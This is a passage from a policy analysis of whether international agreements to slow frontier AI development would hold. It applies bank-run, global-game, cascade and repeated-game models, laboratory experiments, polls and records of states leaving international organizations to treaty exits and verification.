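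Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side fears what the other fears. The same could happen to *q*. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B will leave for reasons of its own, such as a change of government, and this is too low to make A leave. But B may be worrying about A in the same way, and if A thinks this worry raises the chance to 45 percent, that is enough to make A leave.

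### Runs on banks and on treaties

The standard model of how departures cause more departures comes from banking. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed that a sound bank can fail simply because its depositors expect it to. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives an example with 100 depositors who each put in $1. Each $1 the bank invests doubles if held to the end but returns only the original dollar if sold early. A quarter of the depositors will need their money early, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only those 25 do, it sells 32 of its 100 investments to pay them, and the other 68 grow enough to pay the 75 who wait $1.81 each.

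Paying everyone $1.28 at once would take $128, but the bank can raise only $100. If 79 people withdraw early, those who waited get nothing. A patient depositor should therefore withdraw if they expect more than about 56 percent of the others to do so. Expectations of calm or panic are both self-fulfilling, even though the bank has made no bad loans. Diamond thinks that depositors shift from calm to panic only when nearly all of them see something and believe that the others see it too. A newspaper story can cause this shift even among readers who know that it is false.

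The run depends on the extra 28 cents. If the bank paid people who left early only the $1 their share would fetch, nobody would have a reason to hurry.

A state that leaves a treaty withdraws its dues, the access it gave to inspectors and, above all, its own restraint. The remaining members then face a rival that is racing, so each departure makes staying less attractive, as in a bank run. But unlike a depositor, a departing state doesn't drain a shared pool of cash. The tenth state to leave has the same legal freedom to build AI as the first. It has lost only time, which matters only if the members are competing for position. In Aarne and Petrie's terms, a bank that pays out only $1 corresponds to a P(W|D) of one half. The run model is therefore a much better fit for a body that restrains a race than for one that mainly provides services, where a member unhappy with the decline can wait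 and see.

The bank also has a government above it that can insure deposits. This stops runs because patient depositors get their money whatever the others do, but no authority could credibly insure the United States or China against the other's defection. The other classic remedy is to suspend withdrawals once the 25 have been paid. A treaty can forbid exit for a time, but it cannot stop a sovereign state from leaving. More encouragingly, Diamond and Dybvig show that people will still deposit in a bank that might suffer a run, provided the chance is small, so a state can reasonably join a body that it thinks might collapse.

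Diamond and Dybvig's model doesn't determine whether the calm or the panic will happen. The models surveyed in *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) do, because they drop the assumption that everyone knows the facts exactly. The simplest example concerns two investors, but it works just as well for two members of a shared body. If θ stands for how sound the body is, staying is worth θ if the other member stays and θ − 1 if the other leaves, while leaving is worth 0. If both members knew that θ lay between 0 and 1, either outcome, both staying or both leaving, would be stable.

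Now suppose that each member sees θ with a small error. A member whose reading is below 0 leaves whatever the other does. A member whose reading is just above 0 thinks there is nearly an even chance that the other's reading is below 0. That risk lowers its expected payoff from staying by about one half, far more than the tiny amount it could gain, so it leaves too. The same argument then applies to a member with a slightly higher reading, and so on up to one half. Similar reasoning, starting from readings above 1, where staying is always best, shows that members with readings above one half stay. So a body with a θ of 0.4 collapses however small the errors are, even though both members would be better off if both stayed.

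This result makes Aarne and Petrie's limit of 0.74 look optimistic. At that limit, a member would break the agreement even if it were sure the other would keep it. If both may leave at once and there is a little uncertainty about the first defector's odds, Morris and Shin's reasoning lowers the limit to about 0.62. Neither paper contains this figure, and it holds only if each member thinks that going first could backfire. Between 0.62 and 0.74, the agreement fails even though both members want it.

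Public news has a stronger effect in these models than private news of equal accuracy, because it also tells each member what the others have heard. If public information is precise enough compared with private information, calm and panic both become possible again. In Morris and Shin's version, about speculators attacking a currency, extra foreign reserves can prevent an attack without being spent, because they change what speculators expect of one another. In a related model, Heinemann and Illing (2000) found that a more transparent government policy made attacks less likely. That finding is a reason for an inspectorate to publish its findings regularly, though publishing a violation would also do more damage than reporting it privately.

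In another of Morris and Shin's examples, lenders decide whether to renew a loan, and those who refuse get the collateral. Better collateral makes the borrower collapse in a wider range of conditions, because pulling out is less risky for each lender. When the collateral is small to begin with, increasing it can lower the value of the loan. A state that keeps a large reserve of chips in case an agreement fails is in a similar position. It would lose less in a collapse, so it needs less provocation to leave.

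### Cascades among unlike members

Real members differ in how much it takes to make them leave. Granovetter (1978) gave each person in a crowd a threshold in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the number of others who must join a riot before that person will. The same reasoning applies to departures, and one of Granovetter's examples was leaving a dull lecture.

Suppose a body has ten members. One will leave whatever happens, one will leave after seeing one departure, another after two, and so on up to a member that will leave only after the other nine. All ten leave. If the member that was waiting for one departure waits for two instead, only the first member leaves. The average threshold for leaving has risen only from 4.5 departures to 4.6. An observer would probably conclude that the first body was much weaker than the second, which is the kind of inference Granovetter warns against.

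It matters which member changes its mind. If the one waiting for eight departures waits for nine instead, eight members still leave and only two stay. Diplomats trying to save the body should therefore focus on the member likely to leave next.

The rescue may also be temporary. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes cascades less sensitive to small differences in who belongs to the group. In the ten-member body, two members will now leave if a second departure occurs. If either leaves for an unrelated reason, such as an election that brings in a hostile government, the other will follow, and then the remaining members will leave in turn.

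Granovetter's cascade model gives every departure equal weight. In frontier AI, the departure of the United States or China would matter more than the departures of most other members combined. The model therefore suits a pledge among many companies, or a broad treaty, better than an agreement between two superpowers.

### End dates and closing windows

A known end date can destroy cooperation long before it arrives. Suppose two sides play the earlier prisoner's dilemma ten times. In each round, each side gets 3 if both pace themselves and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4. In the tenth round, neither side has any future cooperation to protect, so both race. Since nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, they race then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

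Cooperation can last if the end is uncertain. Suppose each side threatens to race forever after any defection. A defector gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so the threat deters defection if there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another round. Members that expect a body to be gone within a year or so may put the chance lower than that, and then the threat fails at once, even though the treaty has no end date. In a stag hunt, an expected end does not by itself give members a reason to defect, because pacing is the best reply to pacing even in the last round. The harm an end date does therefore depends on how dangerous the members think a race would be.

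Payment deals can fail in the same way. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a leader that pays a laggard to stay out of a technology race. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer threaten to compete, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal at the start.

An agreement may also stop being worthwhile simply because time passes. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so a secret programme launched later in the pause would move faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch the paused leader if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after one year, and 5.7 months after two. The less time there is to respond, the more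 monitoring it takes to deter cheating, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example the agreement stops being worthwhile in month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, even though neither side's aims nor the visible gap between them has changed.

Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower six months behind the leader, but with as much computing power, could catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement could begin at the same monitoring cost. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that two states are most tempted to sprint when they are nearly level.

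Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. In the example, overtaking the paused leader also counts as a victory in itself. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36-month pause still reaches the final milestone first, so the follower would gain nothing by cheating if only finishing first counted.

A fixed end date helps sustain the pause in Gan's model because, late in the pause, a secret programme no longer has time to catch up before the leader resumes on schedule. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a fixed end date undermines cooperation. Cheating there brings an immediate gain, while in Gan's model it takes months of work.

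### Leaving or complaining

None of these members tries to repair the body. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), argued that people in a declining organization can either leave or stay and press for improvement, which he called voice. The possibility of leaving gives force to a complaint. But if leaving is too easy, people don't bother to complain, and those who care most about quality, who would have complained most effectively, may go first.

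Hirschman also saw that nobody can fully leave a public good. Parents who move their children to a private school still live among people whom the public schools educated. A state that leaves an AI body still lives with whatever the other members build, so, unlike a bank depositor, it has a reason to stay and complain. Voice should lower every member's *q* if the complaint gets an answer, but an unanswered complaint may convince the others that the complainer is about to leave.

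### What the remedies change

The table shows the effect of separate changes to the case in which the first leaver wins 60 percent of the time. Each benefit, penalty or payment is worth a tenth of the original agreement's value.

| Change | Both stay | Go first | Go second | Leaving pays once *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Faster detection (odds fall to 0.52) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
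| Benefit for members while the body lasts | 1.10 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Penalty on the first leaver only | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Penalty on every leaver | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Compensation for whoever goes second | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

Quicker detection lowers P(W|D), which reduces the gain from going first and the loss from going second. Detection need not be certain to deter cheating. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of catching a violator in time is enough, though a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the agreement's last workable month from 18.9 to 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. A two-month delay in restarting after an alarm brings that month forward to 10.9. Gan's cost covers only resources and leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might learn,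 which for some governments would be the larger loss.

Notice periods affect the same term, but only when a state leaves openly. If the others can prepare during the notice period, the leaver's odds should move back towards even. Honest members must wait even when they face a real threat, while a state that wants a head start can skip the notice and cheat in secret. A notice is also the kind of public news that can start a rush to leave. Six months gives the others time to persuade the leaver to stay, but also to file their own notices.

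Benefits reserved for members raise the value of staying. Stafford and Trager propose that the leader share some of its discoveries with a laggard that gives up the most dangerous research, much as nuclear powers promised civilian technology to states that renounced the bomb. Unlike cash, shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. Both therefore have a continuing reason to comply, and the bargain can survive imperfect monitoring. When the prize is large, however, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. The leader also gives up part of its lead, and the laggard keeps what it has learned if it later defects, which raises the laggard's P(W|D). Critics of civilian nuclear aid have similarly complained that it helped spread weapons technology.

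Sharing safety research avoids much of that problem, at least in Gan's model, where safety knowledge doesn't speed up capabilities. If both sides match each other's safety work during the pause, the agreement becomes less risky and lasts until month 25.5. A state with a large lead may want more before it joins. With Aarne and Petrie's values, a leader that expects to win 80 percent of the time outside the agreement gets 1.08 by staying out, so the laggard would have to offer concessions worth more than 0.08.

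Penalties lower the value of leaving. As the table shows, a penalty on the first leaver discourages leaving more than a membership benefit of the same size, because members collect the benefit only if the body survives. A penalty that also applies to those who leave in response loses this advantage. Trade restrictions, which the ozone treaty used against outsiders, are one option, but the countries that impose them also lose some trade.

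The threat also has to be believable, and the most obvious threat is to start racing again. Aarne and Petrie assume the injured side would do so, while Gan tests whether it would want to. With the risks that the simulation itself produces, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, against 2.3 percent for a joint pause of 36 months. At those odds the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race too, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Racing becomes survivable enough for the threat to be credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Greater danger makes each side want an agreement more, but it can also leave them unable to enforce one.

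A pledge that binds a member only while others keep theirs raises the value of going second, because the member can respond to a departure without breaking its word. It also makes joining safer. But if ten companies each promise to limit their pace as long as all the others do, one departure releases everybody. If each promise holds while at least seven of the ten comply, the pledges still bind the remaining members after three departures, but those members must tolerate up to three rivals racing ahead of them. Conditional pledges also need an agreed way of judging who has complied, or a false accusation could release everyone.

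Verification built into chips is the most ambitious of these remedies. Aarne and Petrie propose adding to each AI chip a processor, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, that can either prove what the chip has done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Chips that only provide proof should keep P(W|D) close to one half, because the other side learns of a violation quickly. But if the agreement breaks down, both sides can immediately use all their chips for work it had prohibited. That raises P(doom), which discourages defection but makes a collapse more dangerous.

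Chips that enforce the rules prevent most violations outright. But a state that finds a way round the controls can race while its rivals' chips are still restricted. If this raised the first defector's odds to 0.7, leaving would be worthwhile once *q* exceeded about 0.09. So stronger everyday control could make the agreement more fragile if a state suspected that a rival had found a flaw.

Either kind would need extensive joint arrangements. Rivals that didn't trust each other's designs might each supply a processor and require the two to agree, which could raise the overhead from perhaps 5 to 10 percent of a chip's cost. Inspectors would have to watch the factories, keep a register of chip plants and data centres, and test samples. If someone tampered with 1,000 devices, testing one finished device in a thousand would give a 63 percent chance of picking at least one of them, yet a single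 compromised device might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model. Older chips without the processor would need separate controls. And if the rules on the chips expired unless every major power renewed them, any one of those powers could halt the industry by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie think some people might see this as an advantage.

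## Laboratory games and opinion surveys

The calculations so far assume that everyone finds and plays the best reply. Experimenters have paid people to play similar games and counted how often they remain restrained. Most of the players are students and the sums are small, so the results are better evidence of the direction in which people's choices shift when incentives change than of what a government would do with its survival at stake.

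### Paying to avert a disaster

*The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (Milinski and colleagues, 2008) put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everybody kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent. Ten groups played at each level of risk. Five groups reached €120 at 90 percent, one at 50 percent and none at 10 percent.

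A student who pays a fair share of €20 in a successful group goes home with €20. One who pays nothing in a group that fails keeps, on average, €4 at a 90 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. Failure was therefore the sensible outcome at 10 percent, and at 50 percent the two outcomes were worth the same. Only the groups facing a 90 percent risk had a clear reason to succeed, and half of them fell just short.

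Those students could see one another's payments but could not talk. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students in groups of ten each proposed a group target and made a non-binding pledge before paying. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Eight of the ten groups that played this version avoided the loss, as did all ten that played a version where the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20.

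Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know the threshold. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine of the ten groups bought so few that disaster was certain, and the tenth reduced the risk only to 93 percent. On average, these groups proposed 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77.

If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and a player's nine partners have bought 135, that player alone decides whether everybody loses €15. Buying the missing 15 chips costs €6, of which €0.75 comes back. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 return, an expensive chip brings its buyer €0.20 and costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so the group should buy all 200, but no member wants to pay for the second hundred.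 If the group stops at 100, disaster is certain, so even the cheap chips are a waste of money. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns the game from a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, although the disaster is just as bad.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how vague is too vague. If the range is *w* chips wide, an expensive chip is worth buying when 15/*w* + 0.05 is at least 1, so cooperation should be possible up to a width of 15.8 chips and fail beyond it. They tested this with 500 students, 100 for each range:

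| Where the threshold could be | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that the two papers probably share those 200 students. The middle rows are new, and the break comes where the formula predicted. The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. Breaking a pledge carried no penalty in any version, but people mostly kept their pledges when they expected the group to succeed. Two groups with a known threshold still failed, each because a single player gave far less than promised.

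Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models, a real AI developer can't see where the safety line is, and may reason that a little more capability adds only a little risk. But cooperation can withstand more uncertainty about the line when the disaster would be larger. By the same formula, a loss of €95 instead of €15 would have made the expensive chips worth buying even with the threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. Someone who takes extinction seriously might therefore hold back even when the line is very uncertain, though no laboratory experiment can reproduce stakes that high.

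Better science might narrow the range of possible thresholds in time. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested late warnings on 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Each player started with $40, and groups of six had ten rounds to contribute enough to reach a threshold. If a group fell short, its members lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240, until some of them unexpectedly learned of a narrower range halfway through. Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold contributed at least $120, compared with three of the ten that never got a warning. Four of ten groups contributed that much after a warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, and seven of ten did after one that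 narrowed it to between $108 and $132.

With so few groups, the difference between three and seven could be chance, but average payments also rose from $101 to $124, a statistically significant increase. Only two of the ten groups given the sharper warning paid the $132 ($22 per person) that would have made them safe. An AI incident that left experts disagreeing about whether the real danger was close or still some way off would be more like the vaguer warning, which had little effect.

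Communication can also help groups overcome an unequal start. In an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, described by Hurlstone and colleagues, software made three of six players pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing and so ended up richer. Without communication, the richer players went on paying much less. When everyone could announce pledges partway through, the richer players offered to make up the difference, the poorer players believed them, and groups avoided disaster far more often. A leader in AI that wants a laggard to join a pause may have to make a similar offer.

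### When everyone knows the last round

In theory, players who know which round is the last will not cooperate in any round. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 players and ran a new one with New York University undergraduates. The students played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds each, changing partners after every game. The gain from cheating and the loss from being cheated were both small under one set of payoffs and much larger under the other.

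In the eight-round game with mild payoffs, first-round cooperation rose with practice to nearly 90 percent. As players gained experience, cooperation broke down earlier, but the change was slow. Among pairs that did not fail at once, the most common round for a first defection came about one round earlier for every ten games played. In the four-round game with harsh payoffs, first-round cooperation soon fell to around 20 percent.

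Whether players start by cooperating depends largely on how likely their partner must be to return cooperation for it to be worth trying. Embrey and colleagues calculate this minimum probability as 0.19 in the mild eight-round game, above 0.8 in the harsh four-round game, and about 0.4 in both the harsh eight-round and mild four-round games. In those last two games, first-round cooperation mostly stayed between 40 and 60 percent. Extra rounds therefore seem to help because they offer more to gain for the same initial risk, not because they make it harder for players to reason backwards from the final round.

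In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partner to do next, and the answers were generally accurate whether or not the game had a known end. This is weak evidence against the idea that cooperation usually fails through misunderstanding, at least when players see each other's every move.

The students learned to defect earlier by playing the game repeatedly. A government that signs a pause with an end date gets only one attempt, though its staff can work out the backward argument without that practice. The experiment gives some reason to expect a long, valuable pause to hold for most of its term, but less reason to expect that of a short one.

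### Relying on enough others

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested Morris and Shin's account of runs on 345 students in groups of 15. Each student chose between A, which always paid 20 points (50 in half of the rounds), and B, which paid between 10 and 90 points if enough others also chose it, and nothing otherwise. The more B offered, the fewer people had to choose it. In most sessions, B needed ten of the fifteen students when it offered 40 points and five when it offered 60. The experimenters meant B to represent attacking a currency, but the students saw only the letters. B could equally represent staying in an institution that works only while enough members stay.

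When the safe option, A, paid 20, everyone would have gained by choosing B together whenever B offered more than 20. On average, groups in which everyone saw the true amount managed this only when B offered about 40 or more. Groups in which each student saw a slightly different, inaccurate figure needed about 44. The predicted threshold was between 42 and 44. When A paid 50, groups succeeded with B from about 53 with public information and 55 with private information, well below the predicted 64 to 66. Students were therefore more willing to rely on one another than the theory predicts, at least when the fallback was good. But they still needed a higher offer to risk choosing B when A paid more, which fits the argument that a state with a large reserve of chips would leave a failing agreement sooner.

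Public information didn't make the outcome unpredictable, though Morris and Shin's theory suggested it might. With public information, a single value separated B's failures from its successes in 24 of 26 blocks of play, against 9 of 24 with private information. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), reported about the same predictability in both conditions. This is mildly encouraging for an inspectorate that wants to publish its findings. However, the students made 160 choices and saw the results after every ten, practice that the members of a failing treaty don't get.

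The members of an AI body would also be very unequal. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, found that when players are unequal, a simpler rule predicts individual choices better than the full theory. This rule assumes that people act roughly as if every possible share of the other players were equally likely to join in.

### Playing the AI race

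A few researchers have presented the game to players as an AI race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The more often a player chose Unsafe, the higher their chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

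Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90 percent as with 60 percent, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. When the researchers explored the data afterwards, they found that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so.

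The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe move, the effect of a lead seems to disappear or even reverse. The experimenters varied only the risk, so players fell behind through their own and their rivals' earlier choices, and those behind may differ in temperament from those ahead.

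A bigger limitation for this report is that the setback hits only the player who took the risk, so a reckless rival can harm others only by winning. The game tests competition more than shared danger, and it has no agreement for players to join or break.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which people play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. Nobody scored the sessions, but an independent interviewer asked the three lead facilitators what they remembered from almost 200 hours of play between 2020 and 2024.

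The facilitators remembered companies that stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Cooperation usually came only when a government stepped in, by nationalising its companies or forming partnerships with them. Players sometimes agreed to slow down, but deception was common even then. Companies tended to side with their own country, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals, and the facilitators came to think that the best outcomes often required an agreement guaranteeing each state's autonomy.

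These are recollections of a game built around a race, so a race was to be expected and the frequencies mean little. The exercise is more useful for identifying moves that simple models leave out. For example, theft of a rival's AI models or algorithms was among the most common events in all the games, and it would shrink the lead that makes defecting first attractive.

### What people support, and on what condition

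Elected governments also have to consider voters. Roussel and colleagues collect several polls to support their claim that fear of losing control is growing. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. About 60 percent supported that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In October 2025, 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

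The Future of Life Institute, which ran the 2025 poll, had organized the pause letter and was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the institute. A Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the 2025 poll's result, which makes bias less of a worry. But these polls used different questions, so they cannot establish that concern rose between 2023 and 2025.

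The fullest evidence of researchers' opinions is the survey that Aarne and Petrie used to estimate the danger. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, also found that respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Many researchers who worry about a catastrophe may therefore still oppose a pause.

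None of these figures measures support for stopping unilaterally. The 2023 letter asked all AI laboratories to pause, so its supporters were backing a joint limit, at least among companies. The 2025 question made safety a condition but didn't mention what China would do, so someone could agree that superintelligence should wait and still want the United States to keep going if China did. In attacking the proposal, the American Enterprise Institute argued against a unilateral moratorium, which it thought would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

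Majority support for a joint limit, like the remarks at Davos, is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. To tell the two games apart, a pollster would have to ask whether the respondent's country should stop if its rival were certain to stop too. The AI employees who signed the July 2026 letter came closer to stating such a condition, since they asked for an international effort.

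Respondents have nothing at stake when they answer even a well-designed survey question. In the chip experiments, people proposed generous targets and then bought less than half as much when the threshold was vague, even though they were playing for money. A government can learn from a poll whether a limit would be popular when announced, but not whether voters would accept slower growth or a rival's lead two years later.

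Voters may also reward a government for leaving. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) write that some leaders threaten to leave partly to "curry favour with some domestic voters". They cite their own survey experiment on American support for withdrawal, published in 2024. A survey experiment gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a question to see how the wording affects their answers. In their account, talk of leaving appeals to certain groups of voters when a politician ties it to the national interest.

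This appeal is limited to some voters, and approving of an exit in a survey is easier than living with its consequences. But a leader needs only their own supporters' approval. Most of the public could favour limits on AI in general while the governing party's voters supported leaving the body that enforced those limits, especially if the leader told them that China was cheating.

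## The statistical record of states leaving organizations and treaties

Leaders threaten to leave international organizations far more often than they leave them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report a calculation that governments never carry out about 90 percent of these threats. In 2018 Trump threatened to take the United States out of NATO, and the other members hurried to meet their existing promises on defence spending. That year he also threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, but he cancelled the departure before the waiting period ended, after winning lower costs for the United States. A member that expected to gain by leaving first would be unlikely to warn the others and then stay. These threats look more like what Hirschman called voice, an attempt to change an organization from within, backed by the possibility of exit.

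Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news reports and organizations' archives for departures from 1914 to 2022. They included only formal organizations, which have a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. Across 534 organizations and 198 countries, they found 488 exits. Of these, 387 were withdrawals and the rest were suspensions, in which the other members forced a state out. Withdrawals averaged three or four a year, with no recent rise.

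Any one organization therefore rarely loses members. At least one member announced a withdrawal in 1.4 percent of the years that organizations existed, or about one year in 70, according to the closely related dataset compiled for *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024).

Many states that leave also come back. The two researchers put the share at 40 percent in 2024 and at about half in 2026. The United States announced in 1983 that it would leave UNESCO, returned in 2003, left again in 2018, and returned in 2023. In 2025 it announced a third departure, due to take effect on 31 December 2026.

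### Who leaves

States that leave typically want something different from the other members and are losing power relative to them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain both patterns as bargaining. When a state's preferences have drifted away from those of the other members, ordinary persuasion stops working. If the state is also losing power, its threat to leave will be less effective next year than it is now, so it acts early, whereas a rising state can wait for better terms.

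A declining state therefore has a reason to hurry, but it would hurry even if it were sure that everyone else would stay, so this is not a run. According to the 2024 paper, states rarely leave because the members in general have decided that a body no longer serves its purpose. Japan, for example, left the International Whaling Commission after trying for years to end the commission's ban on commercial whaling. Most of the remaining members wanted the ban, so for them the commission was working.

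Some states leave for more mundane reasons. Seychelles left the Southern African Development Community in 2003, when it was short of foreign currency and owed annual dues of $550,000, and rejoined when its finances improved. Nationalist and populist governments do not leave systematically more often than others. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find that states are no more likely to leave organizations with strong powers, although they acknowledge that Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found the opposite in 2021. This disagreement matters for any AI body with the power to send inspectors into data centres.

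The pattern is an average across organizations that deal with coffee, tourism and postage as well as war. In an AI agreement, the stronger side might be the one to lose interest. In Stafford and Trager's model, for example, the leader stops compensating the laggard once the laggard can no longer catch up.

### What happens to the organization

The 2024 study followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014. It counted an organization as dead if it fell below three members, dissolved its secretariat or went ten years without a full meeting, unless another body absorbed or replaced it. By this definition, 136 died. Only 7 percent of those deaths followed a withdrawal by any member. Members of a dying organization mostly don't resign, presumably because it is easier to stop attending.

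A survival analysis estimates how much an event changes the risk of death in the following year, after allowing for such things as an organization's size, region and purpose. Converting the published coefficients into relative risks gives this:

| Event in the previous year | Risk of death compared with no such event | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Any withdrawal | 1.6 times | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| Each additional state withdrawing | 1.3 times | 0.7 to 2.5 |
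| Withdrawal by a founding member | 5.3 times | 1.4 to 20 |
| Withdrawal by an economically powerful member | Practically zero | Not meaningful |

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that withdrawals in general do not hasten the death of organizations. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that, since the first range includes a sixfold increase in risk. A safer conclusion is that nobody has found a general effect, and that any effect has ended few organizations, because withdrawals and deaths are both rare.

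An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, argued that departures by a larger share of the members speed an organization's death. The published analysis did not confirm this, but it contains very few large departures on which to test the claim. In the largest, 63 percent of the members of the Central European Free Trade Agreement left in 2004 to join the European Union, and the agreement soon recruited new members.

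The result for founders is statistically significant but appears to rest on the deaths of only two or three organizations. The sample has 74 withdrawals by founders, and the usual death rate is 0.7 percent a year, so a fivefold risk amounts to fewer than three deaths. Founders may matter because they supply an organization's purpose and much of its legitimacy. But they can also leave because the organization is already failing. Founding members left the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, because the Cold War was ending, which would have finished the alliance anyway.

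The result for powerful members is weaker than it looks. Powerful members are those in the top fifth of the membership by economic output or among its three largest economies. An estimate of practically zero normally means that no organization in the sample died in the year after such an exit. But with 100 of these exits and the usual death rate, there would be no deaths about half the time by chance alone. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report mostly similar results over longer periods, and only five of the 51 organizations that lost a powerful member eventually died. This is some evidence that organizations can survive such a loss, but it does little to show that the loss helps them.

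Four cases suggest that an organization's survival after a member leaves depends on whether it reforms and whether the member returns. UNESCO cut its budget and changed its hiring after the United States left in the 1980s, and the United States later returned. The Food and Agriculture Organization did not reform to please South Africa, which left in the 1960s over opposition to apartheid and returned after apartheid ended. The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996. The United States did not return, but UNIDO cut staff and restructured, and its remaining members supported it. The International Bauxite Association lost Australia, which mined 30 percent of the world's bauxite. The association dissolved after it failed to reform and Australia did not return.

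In another test, organizations whose former members rejoined were less likely to cease to exist than others. Part of this link is automatic, since a state can only rejoin an organization that still exists.

Survival is also a low standard for a body meant to restrain its members. The whaling commission survived Japan's departure, but Japan was then free to resume commercial whaling. An AI body would likewise count as surviving if it kept its secretariat and held meetings after both leading powers had left.

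### Whether one exit leads to another

In 2024, summarizing their research since 2019, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas called contagion one of the main drivers of withdrawal, along with diverging preferences. But in 2026 they wrote that contagion is not the norm and that the vast majority of exits are one-offs.

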